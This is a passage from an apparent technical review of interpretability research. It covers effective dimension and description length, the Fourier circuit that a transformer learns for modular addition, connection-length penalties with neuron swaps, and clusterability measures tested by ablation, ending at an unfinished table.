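Rank describes one matrix at a time, whereas effective dimension describes all the parameters together and also depends on the data. Imagine moving a trained network's weights slightly in some direction and watching how sharply the loss curves upwards. The Hessian, which is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives this curvature for every direction. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues, λ1, λ2 and so on, are the curvatures along them. (These have no connection with the penalty strength λ.) A large eigenvalue means that the data fix the weights tightly in that direction, and an eigenvalue near zero means that the weights can move with almost no effect on the loss. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, take their definition from work by MacKay in 1992:

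effective dimension = sum over all i of λi / (λi + α)

The positive constant α sets how much curvature a direction needs before it counts towards the effective dimension. Suppose a model has four parameters, its eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, and α is 1. The four terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, so the effective dimension is about 2.4 out of 4.

In a linear model with squared errors, an L2 penalty of α/2 times the sum of the squared weights keeps a share λi / (λi + α) of the unpenalised solution along direction i. Raising α from 1 to 10 changes the four shares to 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.001, and the effective dimension falls to 1.5. The penalty barely changes the solution along the direction that the data determine most firmly, and shrinks it almost to zero along those they hardly determine. In a deep network, changing the penalty also changes the eigenvalues, so the formula describes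 a trained network but cannot predict the outcome of training.

Maddox and colleagues trained a small classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points and computed the full Hessian. The loss was flat in the 2,000 least determined directions. Moving the weights randomly within the 500 flattest directions, by half the length of the weight vector, did not change how the classifier labelled any point. A move about a hundred times smaller along the three steepest directions substantially shifted the boundary between the classes. Among image classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly, wider networks had lower effective dimension and predicted new images better, despite having more parameters.

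These results concern prediction and do not show that anyone could interpret the few directions that matter, since each is usually a mixture of weights from all over the network. The measure also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but alters the Hessian, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterisation. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) uses the term "effective dimension" for a different quantity, based on how much the model changes when its parameters vary.

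### Parameters, nonzero weights, rank and description length

When researchers call a network "smaller" or "simpler", they may be counting its parameters, its nonzero parameters, the rank of its matrices, or the bits needed to write it down. The last of these is its description length. The four counts can disagree even for a single matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns:

| Matrix | Entries | Nonzero entries | Rank | What a description has to contain |
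|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dense matrix | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 numbers |
| Rank-one matrix without zeros | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 199 numbers |
| Permutation matrix | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 positions |
| Each entry is the smaller of its row and column numbers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | That rule |

The rank-one matrix is one input pattern of 100 numbers combined with one output pattern of 100 numbers. It has 199 free parameters instead of 200, because doubling one pattern and halving the other gives the same matrix. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and only reorders its inputs. It is very sparse but has full rank because it loses no information. One rule generates the last matrix, although it is neither sparse nor low in rank.

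Describing a sparse network requires specifying which weights are nonzero as well as their values. Gao and colleagues estimate that the positions take about L0 × log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. For 100 nonzero weights among 10,000, this is about 1,300 bits. If each value takes another 16 bits, the total is about 2,900 bits. At the same precision, the rank-one matrix needs about 3,200 bits and the typical dense matrix 160,000. The sparse and low-rank matrices therefore have similar description lengths, although the low-rank matrix has a hundred times as many nonzero entries. If the 100 nonzero weights were among 10 million, their positions alone would take about 2,300 bits.

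Effective dimension is related to description length. Maddox and colleagues explain that a network with a flatter loss gives a shorter description of the data, essentially because weights in flat directions don't have to be stated precisely. But the shortest description may use terms that a reader doesn't know. A person can trace a few nonzero connections without special vocabulary, whereas a rule like the one in the table is useful only after someone has discovered it.

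### The Fourier solution to modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a well-known example of a hidden rule. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and applied weight decay throughout. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

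The trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For a number a, it computes the sine and cosine of wa, where w is 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The attention and MLP layers use trigonometric identities to combine these values into the sine and cosine of w(a + b). The output layer then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998 of the maximum. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, which all reach their maximum together only at the correct answer.

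The network relied on five of 56 possible frequencies. The matrix that turned the activations of its 512 MLP neurons into scores for the 113 answers had a rank of about 10, with one direction for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those 10 directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

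A count of nonzero weights would not reveal any of this, because a sum of a few waves is nonzero almost everywhere, so the matrix that encodes the numbers is dense in its original coordinates. Nanda and colleagues saw the structure only after they noticed that the activations were periodic and used a Fourier transform to rewrite the matrix as a sum of waves. The MLP neurons were easier to label, because for 433 of the 512, a simple formula in one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. But a label such as "frequency 14" is useful only to someone who already understands the method.

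Weight decay contributed to this result in two stages, after the network had memorised the training pairs in about the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the Fourier circuit formed while the sum of the squared weights fell. Finally, that sum dropped sharply as the memorised answers disappeared, and only then did the network succeed on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues explain that the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. In networks trained without weight decay or another regulariser, accuracy on unseen pairs never jumped. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds that weight decay in two-layer networks removes the frequencies that are not part of the solution.

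The L1 penalty, which is better than weight decay at producing zeros, did not lead to the jump at any of the three strengths that Nanda and colleagues tried. They suggest that pushing individual weights to zero works against a solution that spreads each wave over many weights. The comparison was uneven, though, because they added L1 to the loss, while the optimiser applied weight decay directly to the weights. Dropout did lead to the jump at its two milder settings, but the matrix that encodes the numbers was then not sparse in frequencies, so networks can generalise without this sparsity.

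Weight decay isn't essential in every setting. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which grokking occurred without it. Nor do researchers always have to guess the basis. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives the Fourier basis from the statistics of modular addition without assuming it, and describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms. Both the derivation and the original discovery depend on a task with an exact mathematical structure, and most of what a language model does has no known equivalent. (Liu, Gan and Tegmark also trained networks on modular addition, with their penalty on wiring length.)

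### Evidence on low-rank training and interpretation

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that trained the same network with and without a low-rank or low-dimension constraint and compared how well people could understand the two versions. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) lists interpretability among the problems for which low-rank structure could matter, in its discussion of future work. Andriianov and colleagues tested how their penalty affected compression, speed and resistance to wrong labels, but not interpretability.

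The nearest positive evidence comes from small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained them on data about which words occur together in short stretches of text. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months of the year formed a circle. With weight decay, this structure was visible over a wider range of hidden-layer sizes, apparently because sharing a few directions among related words needs smaller weights than handling each word separately. A researcher can recognise the structure in plots, but the experiment did not test whether recognising it helps to predict what a network will do.

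Other researchers have constrained the rank of tools for reading a model, rather than the rank of the model itself. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a nuclear-norm penalty to a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features. On artificial data with known features, the penalty lowered the rank the tool used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the correct value of 1. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trains a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next word. When the tool was trained at rank 64, its error at the final layer was within 7% of the full-rank version's, whereas cutting the full-rank version down to rank 64 after training raised the error by 54%. Training under a rank limit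 can therefore find a different solution from compressing afterwards, which is a reason to test the constraint on models too. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), changing the rank of the adjustable part of a tool's decoder had no clear effect on how interpretable its concepts were.

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on three tasks at once: modular addition, modular multiplication and a sum of squares. Between two and six directions, taken from the path of the weights during training, were enough to rebuild a network with at least 95% of the original accuracy on every task. Yet the individual matrices were hard to compress, and more so with stronger weight decay. In the smallest network, limiting the change in each matrix to rank 64 out of 128 left an average accuracy of 67% with the weakest decay and 3.5% with the strongest. This may be partly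 an artefact of compressing the change from the random starting weights instead of the final weights themselves. Strong decay erases the starting weights, so the change includes a full-rank random matrix with its sign reversed, and any part of it that the compression omits leaves noise in the rebuilt matrix. That explanation doesn't affect Xu's other finding, that removing any one of the most important directions ruined performance on all three tasks. Reducing the network to a handful of directions would therefore still not separate its tasks.

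## Demonstrations on small networks: penalising the length of connections

In brain-inspired modular training, Liu and colleagues give every neuron a position and penalise a weight more if the neurons it connects are further apart. Neurons that exchange a lot of information should then end up close together, in groups visible in a drawing of the network. Weight decay and low-rank penalties ignore the neurons' positions, so they can simplify a network without separating the parts that do different jobs. Liu and colleagues tried their method on eight small tasks, most of which have a structure known in advance.

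### Positions, lengths and swaps

The method begins by placing the network on a plane. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons, and neighbouring rows are a fixed distance y* apart. If positions along a row run from 0 to 1, a connection between two neurons whose positions differ by Δx has this length:

length = A|Δx| + y*

The constant A sets how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises:

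total loss = task loss + λ × sum over all connections of (length × |weight|)

The penalty also includes the biases, each multiplied by y*. For the formula tasks, A was 2 and y* was 0.1. A weight of 0.5 on a connection that runs straight ahead has a length of 0.1 and adds 0.05 to the penalty. The same weight on a connection that runs across half the layer has a length of 1.1 and adds 0.55, so training keeps it only if it helps the task much more than the short one would. If A is 0, all connections have the same length and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty.

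Gradient descent on this loss can get stuck with long connections. Suppose a positive signal travels from an input at position 0 to an output at position 0 through a ReLU neuron at position 1, whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. Each connection has a length of 2.1, so the penalty is 4.2. An idle neuron at position 0 could carry the same signal with a penalty of only 0.2. The share of the signal it carries is the product of its two weights, which is tiny when both are small. Raising both from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.010 to the penalty and carries only 0.0025 of the signal. The distant neuron's weights can then shrink slightly, which reduces the penalty by about 0.005. The first small steps towards the better arrangement therefore raise the loss, so gradient descent keeps the long connections.

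To escape such arrangements, the program sometimes swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. This changes the lengths but not the task loss. In the example, one swap cuts the wiring cost from 4.2 to 0.2. Trying every possible order would take too long, so the program gives each neuron an importance score:

importance = sum of |incoming weights| + sum of |outgoing weights|

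The swapping procedure takes the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer, tests each one in every other position in that layer, and makes the swap that shortens the wiring most, if any does. Liu and colleagues ran it every 200 training steps, with k set to 6 for the formulas and 30 for most other tasks. The procedure could usually move inputs and outputs too, so related variables could end up side by side.

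Liu and colleagues compared the parts of the method on a problem with two outputs, x1x4 + x2x3 and x1x4 − x2x3. With the length penalty and swaps together, the drawing of the network showed two parallel modules, while L1 alone left a fairly sparse network without clear modules. They also deleted the smallest parameters of each network and measured how the error grew. The length penalty beat L1 and did about equally well with and without swaps, so on this problem swaps made the drawing clearer but did not make the network easier to shrink.

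### Formulas, crescents and digits

In the first of three formula tasks, one output depends only on x2 and x4 and the other only on x1 and x3. The trained network split into two unconnected parts, one for each pair of inputs. The second task has the outputs x1², x1² + x2² and x1² + x2² + x3². Three neurons stayed active in one hidden layer, one for each square. The third task is to compute the distance between two points, √((x1 − x2)² + (x3 − x4)²). One hidden layer narrowed to a single active neuron, whose activity closely followed the sum under the square root.

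These networks were so sparse that the researchers could rewrite them as short formulas. In the first task, the network approximates x² between −1 and 1 as:

−1.33x + 1.84 × SiLU(1.53x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). The expression gives 0.98 when x is 1 and 0.83 when x is −1, but the correct answer is 1 in both cases. A reader can therefore see how the network squares a number and where it does this badly, which a drawing of the connections could not show.

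The two moons task is to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points. The trained network had only six useful hidden neurons, and setting any one of its remaining weights to zero caused misclassifications. This network can also be written as a single formula.

For MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues arranged each layer as a grid in three-dimensional space so that neighbouring pixels stayed neighbours. Training removed the connections from pixels at the edge, which are always blank, and the swaps put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the two digits look alike. Most weights in the middle layer were negative, and the researchers suggest that the network identifies a digit partly by the patterns missing from the image. They based this interpretation on the colours of the lines in a drawing, and it is much less specific than the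 formula for x². A referee pointed out that this network, the largest in the paper, was already harder to interpret than the others.

### Addition, permutations and a small transformer

Liu and colleagues also trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59. It represented each number by an embedding, a list of 32 values learned in training. The finished network had three parallel modules. Two arranged the numbers in a circle, and the third arranged them in a bow-tie shape. Nanda and colleagues had found similar circles after a Fourier transform, but in this network the circles were visible in individual neurons.

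Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module, while guessing would give less than 2%. This sharp fall fits better with modules that each supply a partial score, like the frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network, which single out the correct answer only when added together, than with Liu and colleagues' comparison of the modules to voters who correct each other's errors by majority. If three voters each knew the answer, removing one would leave two who still agreed. The drawing shows three separate modules, but an ablation is needed to find out that they all do parts of the same job.

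The next task used the permutation group S4, which consists of the 24 ways of reordering four objects. Given two reorderings, the network had to output the result of doing one after the other. Only nine embedding neurons stayed active. Liu and colleagues describe this number as agreeing exactly with group theory, because each reordering can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. One neuron was 1 for reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

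An appendix to the preprint suggests that this explanation, though consistent with the number of active neurons, is too simple. Liu and colleagues searched for a linear transformation from the matrices to the learned embeddings. The best one left 56% of the embeddings' total squared size unexplained, and 100 searches from random starting points gave the same result. The researchers conclude that the embeddings are not a linear transformation of the matrices, and conjecture that the network combines several representations.

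The last task used a transformer with two layers, each with one attention head. The model saw one example of x and y, where y = wx for an unknown w, and had to apply the same w to a new x. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so all layers had to share one order of channels. Neurons inside an attention head could only swap with others in that head. The researchers removed LayerNorm because it works against sparsity, so the experiment doesn't show how to use the method in a transformer that has it. The trained network was sparse enough that the researchers could see which neurons were active near its output, but no single neuron encoded w. By plotting the neurons' activities against each other, they found that pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

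### The cost in accuracy

Liu and colleagues report either no loss of performance or a modest one. The table gives averages over five runs, taken from the published paper. Errors are mean squared errors, and Q is the modularity score that Clune and colleagues used for their evolved networks.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | L1 | Length penalty and swaps | Q, ordinary | Q, L1 | Q, length penalty and swaps |
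|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent formulas, error | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Shared squares, error | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Distance formula, error | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two moons, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
| Addition modulo 59, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
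| Permutations, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Regression in a transformer, error | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

"Modest" fairly describes the loss on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% in the preprint and by less in the published averages, but it understates the loss on two of the formula tasks. In the preprint, the error rose roughly eightfold for the shared squares and elevenfold for the distance formula, and the published averages show similar increases. The transformer's error more than doubled. The absolute errors were still small. For the distance formula, the square root of the error rose from about 0.011 to 0.036, on distances between 0 and 2.8. The network was still accurate enough to reveal the structure of the formula, but someone who needed precise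 predictions would notice the difference.

L1 alone caused much smaller increases in these two tasks, but the comparison may not be fair. With y* at 0.1 and A at 2, the average length between two random positions is about 0.77, whereas with A at 0 every length is 0.1. Using the same λ for both methods would therefore make the L1 penalty much weaker overall. Liu and colleagues told a referee that they did not know whether sparsity or modularity caused the loss of performance. To find out, researchers would have to vary λ for each method and compare equally sparse networks.

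The paper reports Q scores because the same referee questioned whether some of the networks had modules. The length penalty with swaps gave the highest Q on every task, but on the three formulas L1 alone accounted for 74% to 82% of the increase over ordinary training. The length penalty made the most difference on the permutations, the transformer and MNIST. A higher Q on MNIST does not establish that the network's modules have separate functions.

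### Drawings as evidence

For most tasks, the evidence that the network is interpretable is that the researchers could recognise a structure in a drawing of it. They drew each weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size relative to the largest in its layer. Very thin lines are invisible, so a drawing can look sparse even if few of the weights are exactly zero. The researchers also knew the formula or group behind most tasks before they looked. They did not test whether someone without this knowledge could discover the structure from the drawing or predict the network's mistakes.

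The drawings also vary from run to run. For modular addition, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights. The modules stayed mostly in the same places, but the connections between the second layer and the output changed considerably. Different random seeds gave more varied networks, usually with an odd number of modules. Another referee expected this variation to grow with the size of the network, which would make it harder to find a typical structure. Liu and colleagues list sensitivity to random seeds among the method's limitations. They also note that the user has to choose the geometry, which may require some knowledge of the task. (A clusterability loss, which penalises connections between groups of neurons fixed in advance, needs no geometry.)

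### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its hidden activations back into itself at each time step, so it can process sequences. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed the 400 hidden neurons of such a network on a square grid and trained it on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. Many of the tasks share subtasks, so a group of neurons that specialised in one subtask could serve several tasks. After training with the length penalty and swaps, only about 100 of the 400 neurons mattered much.

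The researchers grouped these neurons by how much their activity varied during each task, then looked at where each group's members were. They called a neuron isolated if none of its eight neighbours belonged to its group. They compared the network with 10,000 versions of it in which the important neurons were shuffled, and found that the original had significantly fewer isolated neurons. Networks trained with L1 or without a penalty were no different from their shuffled versions.

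This result shows that the length penalty makes a neuron's position informative, which helps people find neurons with similar functions. It does not show that the groups are more separate than those in an L1 network. The L1 penalty ignores position, so an L1 network could pass the test only by luck. A stricter comparison would rearrange the L1 network's neurons after training to shorten its connections, and then look for isolated neurons.

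*Growing Brains* provides the comparison of sparsity and error that the earlier paper lacks. On the grid, the length penalty with swaps gave better trade-offs than L1 did, both between error and the number of active neurons and between error and total wiring length. With the neurons in a line, or with a harder set of 84 tasks, the trade-off was about the same as for L1. So on these tasks, keeping connections short seems to reduce accuracy little more than making the network sparse already does.

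Neuroscientists use similar networks to study why brains are organised as they are. *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg et al., 2023) placed recurrent networks in three-dimensional space and limited communication between neurons. The networks became modular and "small-world", with tight clusters but short routes between any two neurons. They also developed a mixed-selective code, in which a single neuron responds to a combination of task variables. This is a success for neuroscientists, since brains have such neurons too, but a problem for anyone trying to label neurons, because the spatial constraints produced modules without giving each neuron a single meaning.

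*Paying the price for reach* (2025) later reported that whether efficient wiring emerges in such networks depends on their size. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, networks based on the real layout of brain regions predicted brain activity they had not been trained on. These networks acquired their brain-like geometry early in training and lost part of it as they learned the task, which suggests some conflict between keeping that geometry and learning the task.

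### Automated circuit discovery

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether the method helps an automatic tool find circuits. He trained five MNIST networks: one without a penalty, one with L1, one with L1 and swaps, one with the length penalty and one with the full method. He then applied activation patching, building on Conmy and colleagues' method for automating the search for circuits.

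To look for a circuit that detects circles, the program runs the network on an 8 and on a 3, which looks similar but has no closed loops. It copies one neuron's activation from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3. If the output scores move towards those for the 8, the program counts the neuron as relevant. It repeats this for every neuron and keeps the most relevant ones in each layer as the circuit. It also looks for a circuit that detects straight lines, using pairs such as 4 and 9.

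In the table, the score difference is the gap between the circuit's output scores and the full network's, with a 95% confidence interval. The circuit's sparsity is a percentage.

| Training | Circles: score difference | Circles: sparsity | Circles: search time | Lines: score difference | Lines: sparsity | Lines: search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 95.4 s | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 86.5 s |
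| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 94.3 s | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% | 86.1 s |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 96.3% | 94.8 s | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 95.8% | 86.9 s |
| Length penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 98.2% | 94.3 s | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.1% | 86.5 s |
| Length penalty and swaps | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 93.8 s | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% | 84.5 s |

Nainani concludes that the full method gives the best circuits and the fastest searches. The clearest result is that its circuits are sparser, partly because the network was already sparser before the search began. Most of the improvement in the score difference comes from having any penalty at all. For circles, the full method is clearly better than L1, but for lines the two intervals overlap almost completely. On images of 3s and 8s, the circle circuit from the full method was 97.04% accurate and the one from L1 was 96.08%.

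The gain in speed over L1 is only 0.6% to 1.8%. Nainani also timed how long the finished networks took to classify images, and the full method was 1.7% slower than L1. A finished network does not use distances or swaps, so this difference may be due to the software or to chance, and so may differences of about the same size in search time. Swaps also needed almost one and a half times as much memory during training and made training much longer.

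The confidence intervals come from resampling the images 50 times, with only one trained network for each method, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues found that variation to be large. The experiment also does not establish that the circuit detects circles, because a 3 differs from an 8 in several ways and the circuit could rely on any of them. Nainani warns that the neurons of a heavily regularised network might be polysemantic.

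### Modules in game-playing agents

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, detect modules automatically, where earlier work inspected networks by eye, and then carry out interventions. They train networks to move an agent through small grid worlds using reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards. In one world the agent must reach the correct one of two keys. In two others, one of them three-dimensional, it must reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles.

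The penalty for each connection uses the logarithm of 1 plus the weight's size times a measure of the connection's length. An L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for a single weight of 2. If the length measure is 1, the logarithmic penalty gives 1.39 for the two weights and 1.10 for the single one, so it favours fewer, larger weights. The researchers swap neurons, delete the weakest connections and then train the network further without the penalty. Removing either the length term or the swaps made the networks less modular.

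In all three worlds, the networks developed modules for different directions of movement, such as left–right and up–down. To find them, Soligo and colleagues started with a standard algorithm that groups nodes to maximise Q. They then merged groups if this made the groups more isolated from each other and more similar to those found from correlations between the neurons' activities. Merging raised the isolation of the modules by 16.8% on average and their agreement with the correlation-based groups by 33.7%. They also changed the weights of individual modules and observed how the agent behaved, which is better evidence of what a module does than its position in a drawing of the network.

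Stronger penalties made the modules more separate but moderately reduced the agents' success. In the obstacle worlds, high penalties made the modules fully independent, and the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions. Part of the simplification therefore came from giving less weight to information the agent needs to avoid collisions. In the world with keys, both modules kept using the input that identifies the correct key, because the agent cannot solve the task without it.

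These networks have only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Liu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning large language models with their method might make them more interpretable, but searches up to October 2026 found no test of it at that scale.

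## Controlled comparisons: whether separated modules do separate jobs

A penalty on long connections can give a network visible groups of neurons, but a drawing of the network can't show whether each group has its own job. To find out, researchers have to measure how separate the groups are, test what each one does, and run the same tests on an ordinary network. This comparison can reverse a result. One team first reported that training for modularity made groups of neurons specialise, and later reported that these groups were no more specialised than those in ordinary models.

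### Cutting a network into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They score a division of the neurons into groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of the edges leaving the group) / (sum of the edge strengths at each of the group's neurons)

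A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated. In the six-neuron example, where the weights from A1 and A2 to B1 and from A3 and A4 to B2 have size 1 and the other four have size 0.1, three possible divisions score as follows:

| Division | Strength of the edges cut | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1 and A3, A4, B2 | 0.4 | 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 = 0.18 |
| A1, A3, B1 and A2, A4, B2 | 2.2 | 2.2/4.4 + 2.2/4.4 = 1.00 |
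| A1 alone and all the others | 1.1 | 1.1/1.1 + 1.1/7.7 = 1.14 |

Splitting off A1 cuts half as much strength as the division above it but scores worse, because a single neuron has no edges inside its group. (*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) halves the whole sum, so n-cuts from different papers are not always comparable.)

A large network can be divided in too many ways to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good division by computing eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. The eigenvectors give each neuron a position, with strongly linked neurons close together, and a standard algorithm then groups nearby neurons. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups for most of their results.

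Unequal weights can produce a low n-cut by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. In the small example, only six of the 70 ways to arrange four weights of 1 and four of 0.1 allow an n-cut as low as 0.18. If a network has a lower n-cut than nearly all its shuffled versions, its low n-cut comes from the arrangement of its weights as well as their sizes.

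In fully connected image classifiers, dropout lowered the n-cut and made networks more clusterable than their shuffled versions. L1 and L2 penalties lowered the n-cut before pruning but made networks less clusterable relative to the shuffles, so their effect came mainly from changing the sizes of the weights. Six large classifiers trained by other researchers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. But a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled versions without being very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier report on the same approach, describes trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

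Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they combined two digits in one image and trained networks to report the sum of the digits modulo 10. A control task used two images of the same digit, so either half was enough to find the answer. Compared with the control networks, those trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but their n-cuts were no lower. This is indirect evidence at best, since it does not show that any group of units handled one half of the image. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) comes closer to measuring function, because it applies the modularity score Q to similarities between neurons instead of the weights between them.

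Filan and colleagues also trained networks to be clusterable. They penalised three eigenvalues of the matrix used in spectral clustering, which are low when a graph is easy to divide. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the penalty improved clusterability with little loss of accuracy. But finding the eigenvalues of a large network's matrix takes a lot of computation.

### A loss that rewards separation

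Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a cheaper measure. They divide the inputs and outputs of a layer into k clusters and compute:

clusterability C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimises:

total loss = task loss − λ × (sum of C over the chosen layers)

The clusters are arbitrary blocks of equal size, such as neurons 1 to 16, 17 to 32 and so on. The researchers tried starting from clusters found by a spectral method, but the advantage disappeared during training. They mostly set λ to 40 and report that other values gave similar results.

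In the six-neuron example, C is 4/4.04, or 0.99, although the links between clusters make up 9% of the total absolute weight. Squaring makes a weight of 0.1 count a hundredth as much as a weight of 1. A network can therefore score close to 1 and still have many weak links between its clusters.

If all weights have the same size, C is 1/k, which is 0.5 for two clusters. Golechha and colleagues found that ordinary networks barely exceed this baseline. An ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, scored 0.6 with two clusters. This is compatible with Filan and colleagues' findings, because a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled versions and still have strong connections between its clusters.

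The loss separates the weights effectively. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small open language model, for two passes through the data:

| Clusters | Chance | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

### Switching clusters on and off

The researchers tested whether a cluster was sufficient for a prediction by zero-ablating all the others, and whether it was necessary by zero-ablating only that cluster.

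One of the four clusters in the CIFAR-10 network was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another was for trucks. A third could recognise ships on its own and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The 2025 paper presents this as specialisation, but shows these results only for the network trained with the loss. It also reports that the intact network was over 95% accurate on every class. A network with one small convolutional layer normally does far worse on new pictures, so the figure may be for pictures from the training set.

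For GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model, the paper does include an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text. The researchers considered only predictions that the intact model got right, and tested each of the four MLP clusters alone. The main text says that most examples need one or two clusters in the modular model, while many need three or four in the ordinary one. But an appendix defines these numbers as how many clusters fail when tested alone, so a count of 1 means that three of the four clusters can each produce the right prediction without the others.

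Under this definition, the result points to redundancy, because three clusters that can each make the same prediction haven't divided the work between them. No cluster sufficed (a count of 4) for about 30% of examples in the ordinary model and about 1% in the modular one. Some predictions may also need little from the MLP clusters, because the attention heads stay on throughout the test.

On modular addition, a one-layer transformer solved the task completely with C at 1 in every component. Its embeddings used waves much like those Nanda and colleagues found in an ordinary transformer, so it had probably learned the same algorithm. The paper argues that separate clusters make the circuit easier to search for, but the waves in the embeddings do not show whether or how the clusters divide the computation.

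The researchers also pruned the CIFAR-10 networks to the smallest circuit for each class. Without the loss, circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average, so the loss made them about 38% smaller. Circuits can be smaller without the clusters being specialised, because dividing a layer into four fully separate blocks removes three quarters of its connections. Pruning then starts from a sparser network, as it did in Nainani's experiment.

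Golechha and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that splitting a layer into clusters would leave far fewer possible features to search through. A layer of n neurons can hold a number of nearly perpendicular feature directions that grows exponentially with n, and splitting it replaces one large exponential with a sum of much smaller ones. This count is valid only if each feature stays inside one cluster, which is part of what the ablations were meant to test. If the previous layer sends the same feature to two clusters, the feature's direction can span both, even with no weights between them.

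### How the conclusion changed

The work went through several versions, starting with a workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, which called the regulariser an "enmeshment loss". The 2025 paper later took the title *Studying cross-cluster modularity in neural networks*, which does not mention interpretability.

| Version | Do the clusters specialise? | Are the circuits smaller? |
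|---|---|---|
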